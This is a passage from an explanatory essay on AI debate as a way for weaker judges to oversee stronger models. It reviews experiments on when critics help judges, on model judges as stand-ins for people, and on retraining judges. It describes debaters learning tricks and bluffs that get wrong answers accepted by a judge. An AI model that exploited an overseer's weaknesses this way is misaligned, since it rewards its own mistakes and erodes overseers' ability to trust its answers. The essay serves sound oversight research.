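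It isn't clear why the judge held up in one set of experiments and not in the other, but any of several differences might matter. Wells and colleagues used a different model and easier problems. The model could solve most of these problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason.

### Which judges a critic helps

Comparing judges without training anything takes much less compute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair answered the question and the weaker one judged the answer. In consultancy, the stronger model argued for its answer. In debate, a critic joined in and could agree or disagree with the answer.

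The gains below are points on a 100-point score that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
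| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. Also, another AI model decided what counted as checking, and the researchers didn't compare its decisions with a person's.

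The judges' mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers. Across the five pairs and four formats (the two above, and shorter versions of each), this made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations, even though most of the answers were right and the judges had more chances to wrongly reject one. In the first pair, the judge accepted about three fifths of the wrong answers in consultancy and about a third in debate. Accepting a wrong answer is usually more harmful for training because it rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

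A single critique gave all the benefit, and further speeches hardly changed the verdicts, whereas a rebuttal had helped the weakened judge. The critic here had no training in winning debates and was free to agree, so Alice had fewer bluffs to rebut. A rebuttal may become useful only after training has taught the critic to mislead.

The judge's ability also has to fall within a certain range. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the first pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3, because the new judge did well without a critic. A judge can also be too weak to use the critic's help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update with added mathematics problems, reports that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability.

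### What a model judge can stand in for

The experiments on unfamiliar science, in which debate made people more accurate, also used AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the accuracy of three other large models changed little.

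Most of the models already knew the answers to these questions, so they had little to learn from debate. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some judges to hold a false view of the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. A model told to hold a false belief may just be following instructions, so it is a poor substitute for a person who really believes it.

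Discussion did not measurably help panels of identical models, as one would expect from copies of one person. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved from 58% to 64%. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the right view gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong view gave it up only 18% of the time.

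A model judge is therefore a bad guide to how much a particular debate would help Anna. It is more useful for studying what training does to a judge, since training takes far more verdicts than people could give. Model judges may even be the case we care about, rather than a stand-in for people, because AI companies could use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues point out. However, their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and a person judging a much more capable system might fail in other ways.

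A frozen model also keeps no memory of a debate after it ends, so it is a good stand-in for the fixed person in the definition of HCH but a poor one for Anna. An experiment with a frozen judge can't show whether she would become suspicious after seeing the same trick in forty answers, or get so used to it that she stopped noticing.

### Updating the judge

The simplest way to change a model judge is to rewrite its instructions, but the same rewrite can improve one judge and make another worse. Elasky and colleagues removed several passages that told the judge to be sceptical and check everything. In consultancy, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose by eight points, apparently because the passages had led it to reject too many right answers. In debate, the gpt-oss judge's score fell by more than five points, partly because it began to make formatting mistakes.

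Researchers have also retrained judges. Kenton and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Lang and colleagues trained a weaker supervisor on material from strong debaters and concluded that debate helps a strong model learn from a weak one. This is some evidence that a judge can learn from debates, but retraining a judge repeatedly while the debaters search for its weaknesses is different. Kenton and colleagues expect such updating to be less likely than debate to keep working as systems become more capable, because debate uses the stronger model's abilities to help the judge.

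Another of their experiments suggests that a fixed judge holds debate back. They trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. He learned to judge well whether Alice was right, but he improved only slowly when he had to bring the frozen judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from. Retraining the judge might therefore have helped more than training Bob further.

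In the simple model at the start of this section, the timing of such retraining matters a lot. After twenty rounds, about 10% of the answers use the trick. If someone checked 20 of the answers that Anna had accepted, there would be a 91% chance of finding at least one with the trick. Once Anna learned to accept answers with the trick no more often than other wrong answers, the trick would almost vanish within a few rounds. Without retraining, nearly every answer would use the trick by round 80, leaving very few right answers to reward. Even after early retraining, a new trick could start to spread, so the checks would have to continue.

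The checker needs to know the right answers, and even answer keys contain mistakes. Elasky and colleagues had AI models review a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the models flagged problems in 646, such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. Questions like Anna's have no answer key. One could retrain the judge on questions with known answers and hope that it also improves on the others. If its weaknesses are the same on every question, correcting them in mathematics might protect it elsewhere. But the debaters would still be looking for tricks that work only on the questions nobody can check.
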